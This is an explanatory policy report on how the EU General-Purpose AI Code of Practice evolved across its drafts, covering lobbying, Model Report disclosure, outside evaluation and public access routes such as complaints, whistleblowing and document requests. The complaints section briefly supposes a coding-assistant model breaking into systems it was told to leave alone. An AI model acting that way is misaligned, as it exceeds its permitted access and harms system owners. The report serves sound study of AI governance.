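It is unclear who wanted the KPIs removed. The unsigned paper on the second draft asked for KPIs that were "as streamlined and outcome oriented as possible", not for their removal, though it opposed requiring companies to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on particular work. Corporate Europe Observatory does not discuss the KPIs in its investigation, and the joint civil society letter does not mention them. Companies benefited from having fewer fixed targets, but that doesn't show that they caused the change. The chairs may have found dozens of indicators too difficult to get right in a few months.

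### Publication of Frameworks and Model Reports

The first draft required companies to publish both their Frameworks and their reports on individual models. Companies could remove information that would increase systemic risk, or sensitive commercial information if publishing it would harm the company more than it would benefit society.

The second draft allowed companies to publish "their Framework and their Model Reports or similar documents". Similar documents included model cards and system cards, which many companies already released with new models, so a company could keep the full report private and publish a document it would have written anyway.

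The chairs said in the second draft that they had made this change after "provider feedback that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome" and went beyond the Act. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the drafters name the group that persuaded them.

They also called permission to remove commercial information a concession, although the first draft had already granted it in nearly the same words. Companies instead gained the option to publish a substitute.

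Providers won another change in the same round. Under the first draft, providers would have had to send the AI Office their report on a model before deciding to release the model. They worried that this might imply that they needed approval, so the chairs made the report due at the time of release.

The third draft required companies to publish information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The final version commits them to publish "summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports as necessary". Over the four versions, a duty to publish the documents with redactions became a conditional duty to publish summaries.

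The Commission's explanation, that the removed provisions had no legal basis, is incomplete. The AI Office gave the chairs legal advice during the drafting, yet all three drafts contained some duty to publish. The final Code still contains one, so the Act cannot rule out all duties to publish. The Commission's lawyers may have reached their view late, or thought a summary was easier to justify than a full report.

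### The five provisions compared

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code | Whose requests prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required, with exclusions | Optional | Not on the main list, but companies must consider it | Companies on the list; civil society and lawmakers on the duty to consider |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" testing | Required in two situations | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exemptions | Mostly civil society |
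| Copyright checks on others' datasets | "Reasonable" due diligence | Assurances and sample checks | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | No measure | Companies |
| KPIs | Planned | Dozens | None | None | Unclear |
| Publication of Frameworks and Model Reports | Both documents, with redactions | Both, or similar documents | Information "where necessary" | Summaries "as necessary" | Companies |

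The campaigners' claim that the companies weakened the Code fits the provisions on publication and copyright well, but it fits outside evaluation poorly, because that requirement survived objections from Google and others. The investigators published their findings in April 2025, before the chairs restored some protection for fundamental rights, so their account describes the third draft better than the final Code.

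Between the third draft and the final text, civil society gained ground on fundamental rights and held its position on outside evaluation and manipulation. But it lost ground on publication, and rightsholders lost the last of the dataset checks. Companies therefore did not simply win more with each round.

### How far a matching change proves influence

A vague request is weak evidence that a company influenced the Code, because almost any revision could satisfy a company that asks for a "streamlined" Code. If a company asks for a numbered measure to be deleted and a later draft omits it, that is better evidence, but someone else may have asked for the same deletion.

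The joint letter's influence is also hard to establish. Its signatories wanted fundamental rights back among the systemic risks, and so did lawmakers and parliamentary officials. The final text moved in that direction, but no one can tell from the wording which of them persuaded the chairs. Lawmakers who had negotiated the definition of systemic risk may have had more influence on how the chairs understood it than a campaign group did.

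It is hard to tell whether legal limits or lobbying led to a change, because companies often lobby with legal arguments. Providers said that publishing Model Reports went beyond the Act, and the Commission later gave a similar reason for removing provisions on public transparency. The providers may have persuaded the Commission, or it may have reached the same view on its own.

Legal doubts alone do not explain the pattern, however. Ebers and the companies also argued that the Act does not require outside evaluation, but outside evaluation stayed in the Code. The drafts do not show whether the chairs or Commission officials decided to keep this contested measure and drop the other.

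Bargaining makes the comparison harder still. A company that expects a compromise may ask for more than it needs. If it demands that evaluation be voluntary and gets two exemptions, it appears to have lost, even if it wanted only the exemptions. The chairs could likewise have started with strict measures they were willing to give up.

Comparing drafts also misses influence on the first draft. Its listed sources include the consultation, the first provider workshop and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks before the drafting began, and the Code adopted the same kind of document as its main tool. This may have been sensible, since the companies already knew how to write one, but it meant the discussion started from a form of regulation that suited them.

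Some requests never reached any draft, so comparing the drafts doesn't reveal them. Nina George of the European Writers' Council wanted companies to disclose every copyrighted title they had used for training, because authors otherwise can't tell whether a company ignored their refusal. None of the drafts required this, which was a major defeat for the writers.

### The missing submissions

The best evidence would be the comments participants sent to the chairs. A researcher could sort them by type of organisation, record the changes each group requested, and check how often those changes appeared in the next draft. That would show whether companies succeeded more often than campaigners with similar requests, and whether changes that look like concessions to Google also had support from universities or small businesses.

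No such study is well known, and the Commission does not appear to have published the submissions as a set. Gorwa had to request the responses to the first consultation from the Commission. Some participants have released their own papers, and other papers have surfaced through lobby registers or leaks, but they are not a representative sample. Google's and Microsoft's papers attracted attention partly because investigators were looking for them, and a small company may have made the same points without anyone noticing.

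The Commission has the material for at least a basic count of which kinds of organisation asked for what. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the form for comments on that draft, required respondents to give their type of organisation, their working groups and the sections they were commenting on. Even without names, the answers could show which kinds of organisation wanted to keep the publication of Model Reports and which wanted to drop it. The forms on the second draft could show the same for the KPIs. The forms would not cover what companies told the chairs in workshops or private meetings.

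## What the Code lets the public see about a single model

Companies got most of what they wanted on publication. How much outsiders lose depends on the rest of the safety and security chapter, which determines who makes each decision about a model and who can read the reasons for it.

### The provider sets the limit and applies it

A signatory decides for itself how much systemic risk is acceptable, following the steps in Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers of danger, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must justify its tiers and leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.

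Two companies could set different limits for cyberattacks and both comply with Measure 4.1, provided each could justify its choice. The AI Office can compare the limits because each company must give the Office its full Framework within five business days of approving it.

Under Measure 4.2, the company applies its own criteria to the model and may release it only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting access or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The Code does not require the AI Office's approval at any point.

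Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions it has little power over. She adds that nobody compels providers to disclose their judgements as decisions, such as when they stopped testing and why. Her first point fits Measure 4.1 well. Her second is too strong for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to record their "key decisions" and their reasons for choosing particular methods. But a company must hand over that record only if the AI Office asks, and the Code gives nobody else a right to ask.

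### What the AI Office receives

The company makes its case for a particular model in the Model Report. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out the contents:

- A description of the model, how the company developed it and how people are likely to use it. As Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, explains, this includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything).
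- A detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed.
- All test results that matter for understanding the risks, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored each test.
- Any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers.
- Developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

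For each relevant test, the company must include at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. A score alone doesn't show why a model failed a task. The samples may show that it lacked the skill, refused to help, or lost its connection to the test software halfway through.

Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and only if the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A strict contract could therefore keep an evaluator's report out of the file. The company must still tell the AI Office why it chose the evaluator, and must describe the access it gave or have the evaluator do so directly. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify that.

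Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer, about three weeks, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must then immediately send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk picture. The test results can follow later, when people may already have been using the model for weeks. An overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the report as due before release, which is slightly too strict.

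The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. This exception could matter for tests related to nuclear weapons, because some of the information needed for a realistic test is classified. An American company might have to withhold the results of such a test from a European regulator.

The company must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a large gain in the model's abilities. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

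### What outside evaluators can test and publish

The Code gives outside evaluators two roles. They contribute evaluations to the company's full risk assessment, which the company must complete before release (Appendix 3.5), and they research models already on the market (Measure 3.5).

In both cases the evaluator must be "independent external", which means it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The definition does not expressly rule out payment. A large university could probably accept a fee and remain independent, but a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer probably could not.

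Under Appendix 3.5, the company must bring in qualified evaluators for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies:

1. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.
2. The company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

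Evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. The company must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. Access can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that they can test what it can do when it doesn't refuse requests. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

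The word "adequate" leaves much to negotiate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside evaluations should work, what they should cover or how evaluators should disclose the results. It describes depth of access as a central difficulty. An evaluator who thinks the access was too shallow can tell the AI Office, but the Code provides no procedure for getting more.

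Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give "an adequate number" of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company publishes its criteria for choosing the evaluators. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt from this requirement too.

The company promises not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, whether by legal or technical means, such as suing them or closing their accounts. The protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. The delay can be longer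 in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

A six-week wait to publish is tolerable for most research, and it gives the company time to fix a dangerous flaw. But the limit applies to evaluators who study models already on the market. Appendix 3.5 sets no similar limit for those who take part in the assessment before release. Measure 7.4 is worded as if these evaluators control the publication of their findings, but it doesn't give them that control, so their freedom to publish depends on their contracts.

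Such contracts can be generous to evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Frontier Risk Report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval, though the Code does not require developers to accept such terms. The paper recommends that companies have only narrow rights to redact such reports and that evaluators explain whether any redactions affect their conclusions.

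### When a company must publish a summary

Everyone else depends on Measure 10.2, which requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company therefore might not have to publish anything, and if it does, it only has to publish as much as is necessary for that purpose.

The meaning of "necessary" is open to dispute, but the word is better read broadly, because the chapter's text calls for an interpretation that helps assess and reduce systemic risk. An outside researcher may spot a weak test that both the company and the AI Office missed, and a hospital that learns that a new model is good at hacking can strengthen its defences. A company could argue for a narrower reading, in which a public summary adds nothing to the assessment of risk because the AI Office already has the full report.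 The duty would then almost never apply. Measure 10.2 doesn't state who decides what is necessary, so the company judges first and the AI Office has to object if it disagrees.

On either reading, publication has to help manage risk, so a voter's interest in knowing whether a company keeps its promises is not enough on its own.

A company that does publish need only provide "a summarised version". The summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure doesn't expressly require the company to publish its test scores, samples, reasons for releasing the model or the names of the evaluators.

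The company can also remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. It doesn't have to mark what it has removed. It also doesn't have to weigh its commercial interest against the benefit to society, which the first draft would have required. The measure sets no deadline for publication and mentions the company's website only as an example of where the summary could appear.

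### Models that count as similarly safe

A company does not have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It can skip the summary of its Framework only if all its models qualify.

Under Appendix 2, the new model must meet three conditions for a given risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must be no other reason to think it is materially more dangerous.

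The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. An older model can therefore serve as the reference without its own Model Report, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

The same status also exempts the company from outside evaluation before release and from giving evaluators free access afterwards. A model that qualifies for every risk could therefore reach the market without an outside evaluation or a public summary. The AI Office would still receive a Model Report with the company's justification for the status, but nobody else could check the comparison.

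This exemption should matter less for the most dangerous models, since a model that clearly outperforms its predecessors can't meet the benchmark condition. It will mostly help companies that release smaller or cheaper versions of models they have already assessed.

### No public comments on a report

The Code provides no public comment period on a Model Report, before or after release. Signatories recognise the importance of engaging civil society and academics in understanding a model's effects, and the suggested research methods include community consultations and regular talks with affected people. These methods let a company gather information, but the people it consults have no right to see the report or get a reply.

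A company must also describe in its Framework whether and how input from governments or other outsiders influences its decisions to proceed, though it could comply by saying that such input has no influence.

The Code doesn't prevent a company from publishing more than it has to. Measure 7.7 mentions a publicly accessible link as one way to give the AI Office the report, so a company could put the whole document online.

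### The confidentiality duty in Article 78

The AI Office can't simply publish the reports itself. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, intellectual property, inspections and audits, security interests, legal proceedings and classified information. The purpose, according to Recital 167, is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between the authorities.

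Companies have a fair argument for this protection. A full Model Report may describe how a model works, how the company guards it against theft and which safeguards are weak. A company that expected the AI Office to publish all this would have a reason to write as little as possible.

But Article 78 protects particular interests rather than requiring every page to stay secret, and a paragraph explaining why a company chose a certain limit may not affect any of those interests. However, the words "in particular" before the list leave room for other interests. How far the article's limited scope helps an outsider who requests documents is a separate legal question.

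The article restricts the people who receive the information, so it does not prevent a company from publishing its own report. It also leaves authorities free to issue warnings. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to keep it confidential, so a foreign regulator could read a report that people in the EU cannot.

### An invented example

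In an invented example, a provider tests a new model on 200 hacking tasks, and the model solves 76 of them, or 38%. The provider has set its own limit at 50%, so it concludes that the risk is acceptable, with a margin of 12 percentage points, and releases the model.

Now suppose the test software crashed during 30 of the 124 failed tasks and the provider didn't notice. If the model could have solved all 30, its true score would be 106 out of 200, or 53%, which is over the limit.

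The AI Office receives the score, the method and at least five random samples. If it receives exactly five, there is about a 44% chance that none comes from a crashed task. Even if one does, it may look like a stray error. If the AI Office asked for 50 samples, it could expect seven or eight from crashed tasks and would probably realise that something was wrong. So it can find the mistake, but it may first have to suspect a problem and ask for more samples.

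An outside evaluator could find it more directly by running similar tasks with working software, but would have more trouble judging the 50% limit. The Code entitles evaluators to the information they need to test the model, which may not include the company's reasons for choosing that limit.

A citizen might read only that "the model did not reach our threshold for cyber risk". That statement would probably satisfy the requirement for a high-level description. The citizen could try the public version, but a refusal to help with hacking would not show what the model can do without its safeguards.

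| Question | AI Office | Outside evaluator | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 38% the right score? | Can study the method and samples, and ask for more | Can run its own tests | Cannot check without published details |
| Could a skilled attacker get more out of the model? | Can read how hard the company's testers tried | Can try it, possibly on a version with few safeguards | Can try only the public version |
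| Is 50% a sensible limit? | Can read the justification in the Framework | Only if the company shares its reasons | Only if the company publishes the limit and its reasons |
| Is the model still below the limit six months later? | Usually receives an updated report | Can test again if it has access | Depends on whether the company publishes an update |

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses a similar problem with models that companies use internally. It acknowledges that outsiders can hardly confirm a company's report without access to the models, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That may be true, but the provider in the invented case made an honest mistake, and a summary written in good faith would repeat it.

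### What signatories have published

The largest signatories publish far more than a sentence about a threshold, and many did so before the Code existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions of these documents in force in autumn 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since published others.

| Company | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
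| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Updated Responsible Scaling Policy | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 |

Companies may have published the two newest kinds of document, the compliance and governance frameworks, more because of Californian law than because of the Code. Anthropic presented its compliance framework as a response to California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its governance framework for both SB 53 and the Code. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires publication only where necessary.

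OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest example of a published summary, because the company calls it the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. At the highest cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI says it uses preset test scores to judge whether a model may have reached a new tier, but does not give the scores. In the invented example, a reader would know roughly what the limit meant but not that it was 50%.

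The summary contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as "exploratory". Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four. A company can use other criteria only for risks outside these four. The full Framework may contain tiers that the summary leaves out, or OpenAI may not have met the measure when it published the summary. Readers of the summary can't tell which is true, but the AI Office can check the full version.

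OpenAI also writes in its summary that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, whereas Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies. Someone who relied on the summary would therefore get the wrong idea of what the company has promised. The wording doesn't prove that OpenAI skips these evaluations, since a summary need not repeat every commitment.

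The main public documents about individual models are system cards, which cover a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. OpenAI writes that it records its assessments in a Model Report and publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting" at launch. A system card can therefore serve as a Model Report summary without being called one, which makes it hard to count the summaries.

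Anthropic publishes system cards too, along with Risk Reports every three to six months. According to its July 2026 account, the Risk Reports cover possible routes to harm, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk, and independent outsiders review them. These reports are closer to the justification in a Model Report than anything Measure 10.2 clearly requires. But Anthropic lists them among its voluntary commitments, so it could stop publishing them or shorten them.

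OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described the company's preparations on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its power to impose fines. OpenAI pointed to its system cards, its testing by outside experts and its public Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec covers some of what a Model Report must contain about intended behaviour. The rest of the account is general. It gives no test results for any model and doesn't mention how many Model Reports OpenAI had sent to the AI Office.

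### How complete the published documents are

No study appears to have measured the published summaries against Measure 10.2, and the existing studies use other criteria. Such a study would be difficult because researchers would need the full reports to see what the companies had left out, and they would have to decide what was "necessary".

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches each measure in the Code's third draft with relevant passages from companies' public documents. It shows which practices companies had already described publicly, but it uses a draft of the Code and does not assess whether any company complied.

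*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, which was to be expected because the paper compared the companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The more useful finding is that many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. Publishing more documents of this kind would not solve that problem.

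According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow their own frameworks, because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and standardised outside audits are lacking.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) judged documents about individual models more favourably. They scored the documentation of 50 models and gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. But their criteria came from an annex of the Act that applies to high-risk AI systems and from a Stanford transparency index, so the scores do not measure compliance with the Code. A complete document can also be wrong, as the invented example shows.

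Even a relatively open system card can leave readers to take its most important numbers on trust. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depended on the company's own test software, on very large amounts of computing power or on settings that customers can't use. Simula notes that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about how its models compare with others and about contamination (test questions leaking into the training data).

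System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Some evaluators, including METR, publish more themselves. Some analyses find that the quality of reporting on outside evaluations has declined over time.

The European Commission announced that it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every measure immediately, so gaps in the first year do not necessarily mean that a company broke its commitments.

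The one count of missing documents concerns a different duty, the public summary of training content that the Act requires from every provider. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published when enforcement began in August 2026, assessed 39 summaries and reported that 20 more did not exist or could not be found. The researchers came across even the Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI summaries by accident. Unlike that duty, Measure 10.2 requires publication only "if necessary", so an outsider who finds no summary of a Model Report can't tell whether the company has broken its commitment or decided that publication was unnecessary.

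## How outsiders can test a provider's claims under the AI Act

If a researcher thinks a safety test in a company's system card was too easy, or can't find a summary of a Model Report, the company doesn't have to explain. The researcher can turn to the EU authorities, but most of the formal routes are closed to the general public or don't cover a model's safety.

| Route | Who can use it | Does it cover a provider's safety duties? | What the user gets back |
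|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit |
| Downstream provider's complaint | Companies that build products on another company's model | Yes | The same, and sometimes a chance to comment before the Commission closes a case |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work for or with a provider | Yes | Updates through a secure inbox |
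| Alert from the Scientific Panel | The panel's experts | Yes | The Commission may act on it but doesn't have to |
| Advisory Forum | Members chosen by the Commission | Only in general terms | No answer about a particular model |
| Request for documents | EU citizens and residents | Yes, if the Commission holds the document | A decision with reasons, which the person can challenge |

### Complaints

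Anyone can file a complaint through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but not about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers. The tool is for AI systems, meaning finished products, that the AI Office supervises itself. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that these are mainly AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and products a company builds on its own model. A user could therefore complain that a chatbot hides that it is a machine, but not that the developer tested the underlying model badly.

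Companies that build on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, which the Commission opened just before its enforcement powers began. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers all the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including the assessment of systemic risks. The company must show that it qualifies, set out the facts and say which rule it thinks the provider broke. For example, a firm that sells a coding assistant might notice the model breaking into systems it was told to leave alone, and complain that the provider had underestimated this risk.

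The firm has no right to see the Model Report, so it would have to base its complaint on the model's behaviour and whatever the developer had told it. It also can't complain anonymously. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and PPC Land notes that the accused provider can get access to the file to defend itself. A small company whose only product runs on that provider's model therefore has a strong reason not to complain.

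A charity or university might be able to use this channel if it offers its own AI product built on the model. Other people can still write to the AI Office, which can investigate on its own initiative, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. A well-documented letter could prompt an investigation, but the sender would have no formal role in it.

Rightsholders can also complain directly to companies that signed the Code, because its copyright chapter requires them to accept complaints. OpenAI takes these complaints, along with requests for model documentation, through a form called *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. The form has no option for reporting a suspected breach of the safety and security chapter, though OpenAI accepts reports of security flaws separately.

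### Whistleblowers

Someone inside a company may know things that no outsider could find out. In the invented example of the crashed hacking tests, an engineer who noticed the crashes could send the test logs to the AI Office.

The AI Office launched a tool for whistleblower reports at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An outside evaluator under contract to a provider might count as a contractor. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* allows anonymous reports with supporting documents, and the AI Office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report.

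At first, the Commission's whistleblower tool came with a warning that the law did not protect people from retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, reports made through the tool have been covered since 2 August 2026 by the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which does provide protection. The directive may help an engineer in California less than one in Paris, and most of the companies with the strongest models are American.

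### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The Commission chooses the members of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It must give its reasons and can include information it gathered itself. The Commission may then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model, but the Act doesn't require it to do either.

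A researcher outside the scientific panel can't issue an alert but could take evidence to a member. That may work better than writing to the AI Office, since members have the expertise to judge a technical argument and their alerts have legal status. Panel members can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if they need it for their work.

Panel members can get much more access to a model if the Commission appoints them to evaluate it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for enforcement, lets the Commission appoint them directly. It normally has to choose other experts through an open call or a procurement procedure.

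When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the same access that the provider's employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Before appointing an expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

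These terms are much stronger than the "adequate" access that the Code promises to evaluators chosen by a provider. But the experts work for the Commission and must keep what they learn confidential. A provider can also object to an expert it thinks lacks the required independence or expertise.

The Advisory Forum has a wider membership, including businesses, civil society and academics. It advises the Commission and the AI Board on how to apply the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members elected two co-chairs for two-year terms at the forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company, represents commercial ones.

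CDT Europe criticised the drafting of the Code, and its deputy director now holds a formal post. The two sides have equal standing in the forum, which they did not have in the drafting. At the November meeting, the AI Office updated members on its enforcement work, and they discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents. These are general subjects, and the forum has no right to read a Model Report or to have the AI Office reopen its judgement of one.

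### Who gets a hearing in a case against a provider

The procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They apply when the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.

Most of the procedural rights belong to the provider. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to answer them. It can also request access to the file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read even the confidential documents, as long as they don't pass them on.

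If a downstream provider's complaint led to proceedings, the Commission must let the provider give its views before closing the proceedings without taking action. This is the only right the provider gets, and it doesn't apply if the Commission never opens proceedings. The rules on hearings and access to the file don't mention researchers, campaign groups or people whom a model has harmed.

The provider has the strongest rights, which is fair because it faces a fine, but this means only the provider can dispute the Commission's reading of the evidence. If the Commission accepted a weak safety argument, nobody in the proceedings would have both a reason to object and access to the documents.

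### Asking for the document itself

Regulation 1049/2001 gives people in the EU a right to see documents held by EU institutions, including those received from companies. Someone could therefore ask the Commission for a particular Model Report. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply and must give reasons for a refusal. The applicant can ask it to reconsider and, after a second refusal, can go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

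The Commission can refuse disclosure if it would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would endanger public security, even if there is a strong public interest in disclosure. This second exception would presumably cover details of how to bypass a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

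Normally, the Commission must read a requested document and release whatever parts it can. For some kinds of file, such as those on mergers and state aid, the courts allow it to rely on a "general presumption" that disclosure would do harm, and to refuse without examining each document. A dispute about the social media platform X centred on whether such a presumption covers a company's report on its own risks.

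### The request for X's risk assessment

X falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including illegal content and harm to elections or children. They send reports on these assessments to the Commission and must publish them within three months of receiving an independent audit report.

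X submitted its first report on 14 September 2023, and 12 days later a journalist asked the Commission for a copy. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* describes most of what followed:

- **8 November 2023:** The Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests. The journalist asked it to reconsider.
- **December 2023:** The Commission opened a formal investigation into X, based partly on the risk assessment.
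- **June 2024:** The Commission refused again, now relying on a general presumption because the report was part of an investigation. The journalist complained to the Ombudsman in September.
- **27 November 2024:** X published a redacted version on the last day allowed. The journalist objected that "key parts" were missing.
- **3 November 2025:** The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration and recommended that the Commission examine the report itself, including the redacted parts, and release as much as possible.
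- **7 May 2026:** Anjinho closed the case after the Commission rejected her recommendation.

The Commission compared its investigation with a merger case. Under the DSA, only the parties concerned have a right to see the investigation file, and officials have a duty of professional secrecy. The Commission argued that releasing the report would undermine both rules. It said companies would trust the Commission less and become reluctant to cooperate, and that outsiders might interfere with the investigation or the audit.

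Anjinho answered mainly that the DSA, unlike merger law, makes platforms publish these reports, whether or not the Commission is investigating them. A platform may redact sensitive passages but must publish the rest, so it can't expect the whole report to stay secret. She also doubted that early disclosure would have disturbed the audit, since the Commission had already published details of its case against X.

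According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), the Commission also argued that if it consulted a platform about a request and got no reply, it would have to judge for itself which passages were sensitive. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, replied that on this reasoning the Commission could never release any document written by someone else. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission must judge what is sensitive even when the platform does reply.

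The Commission's weakest argument was that wanting to check whether a platform obeys the law is a private interest. The journalist wanted to inform readers about X, which public bodies across Europe were using, though some had stopped because of disinformation. Anjinho found a "growing and important public interest" in timely information about such risks, and cited the rapid development of AI tools as one reason.

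The Ombudsman confirmed her finding of maladministration, but her findings are not binding, so the Commission did not have to release anything. More than two and a half years after the request, the journalist still had only the redacted version, which X had published because the DSA required it to. The journalist could have asked the General Court to annul the refusal instead, but a lawsuit also takes time and money.

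### How far the case applies to Model Reports

A Model Report, like X's report, is a company's own account of its systemic risks, and the Commission may use it as evidence against the company. Anjinho's answers to the Commission's last two arguments would apply equally to a Model Report. The Commission could still have to decide which parts are sensitive, and people have at least as much reason to care whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon as they do to care about the risks in X's report.

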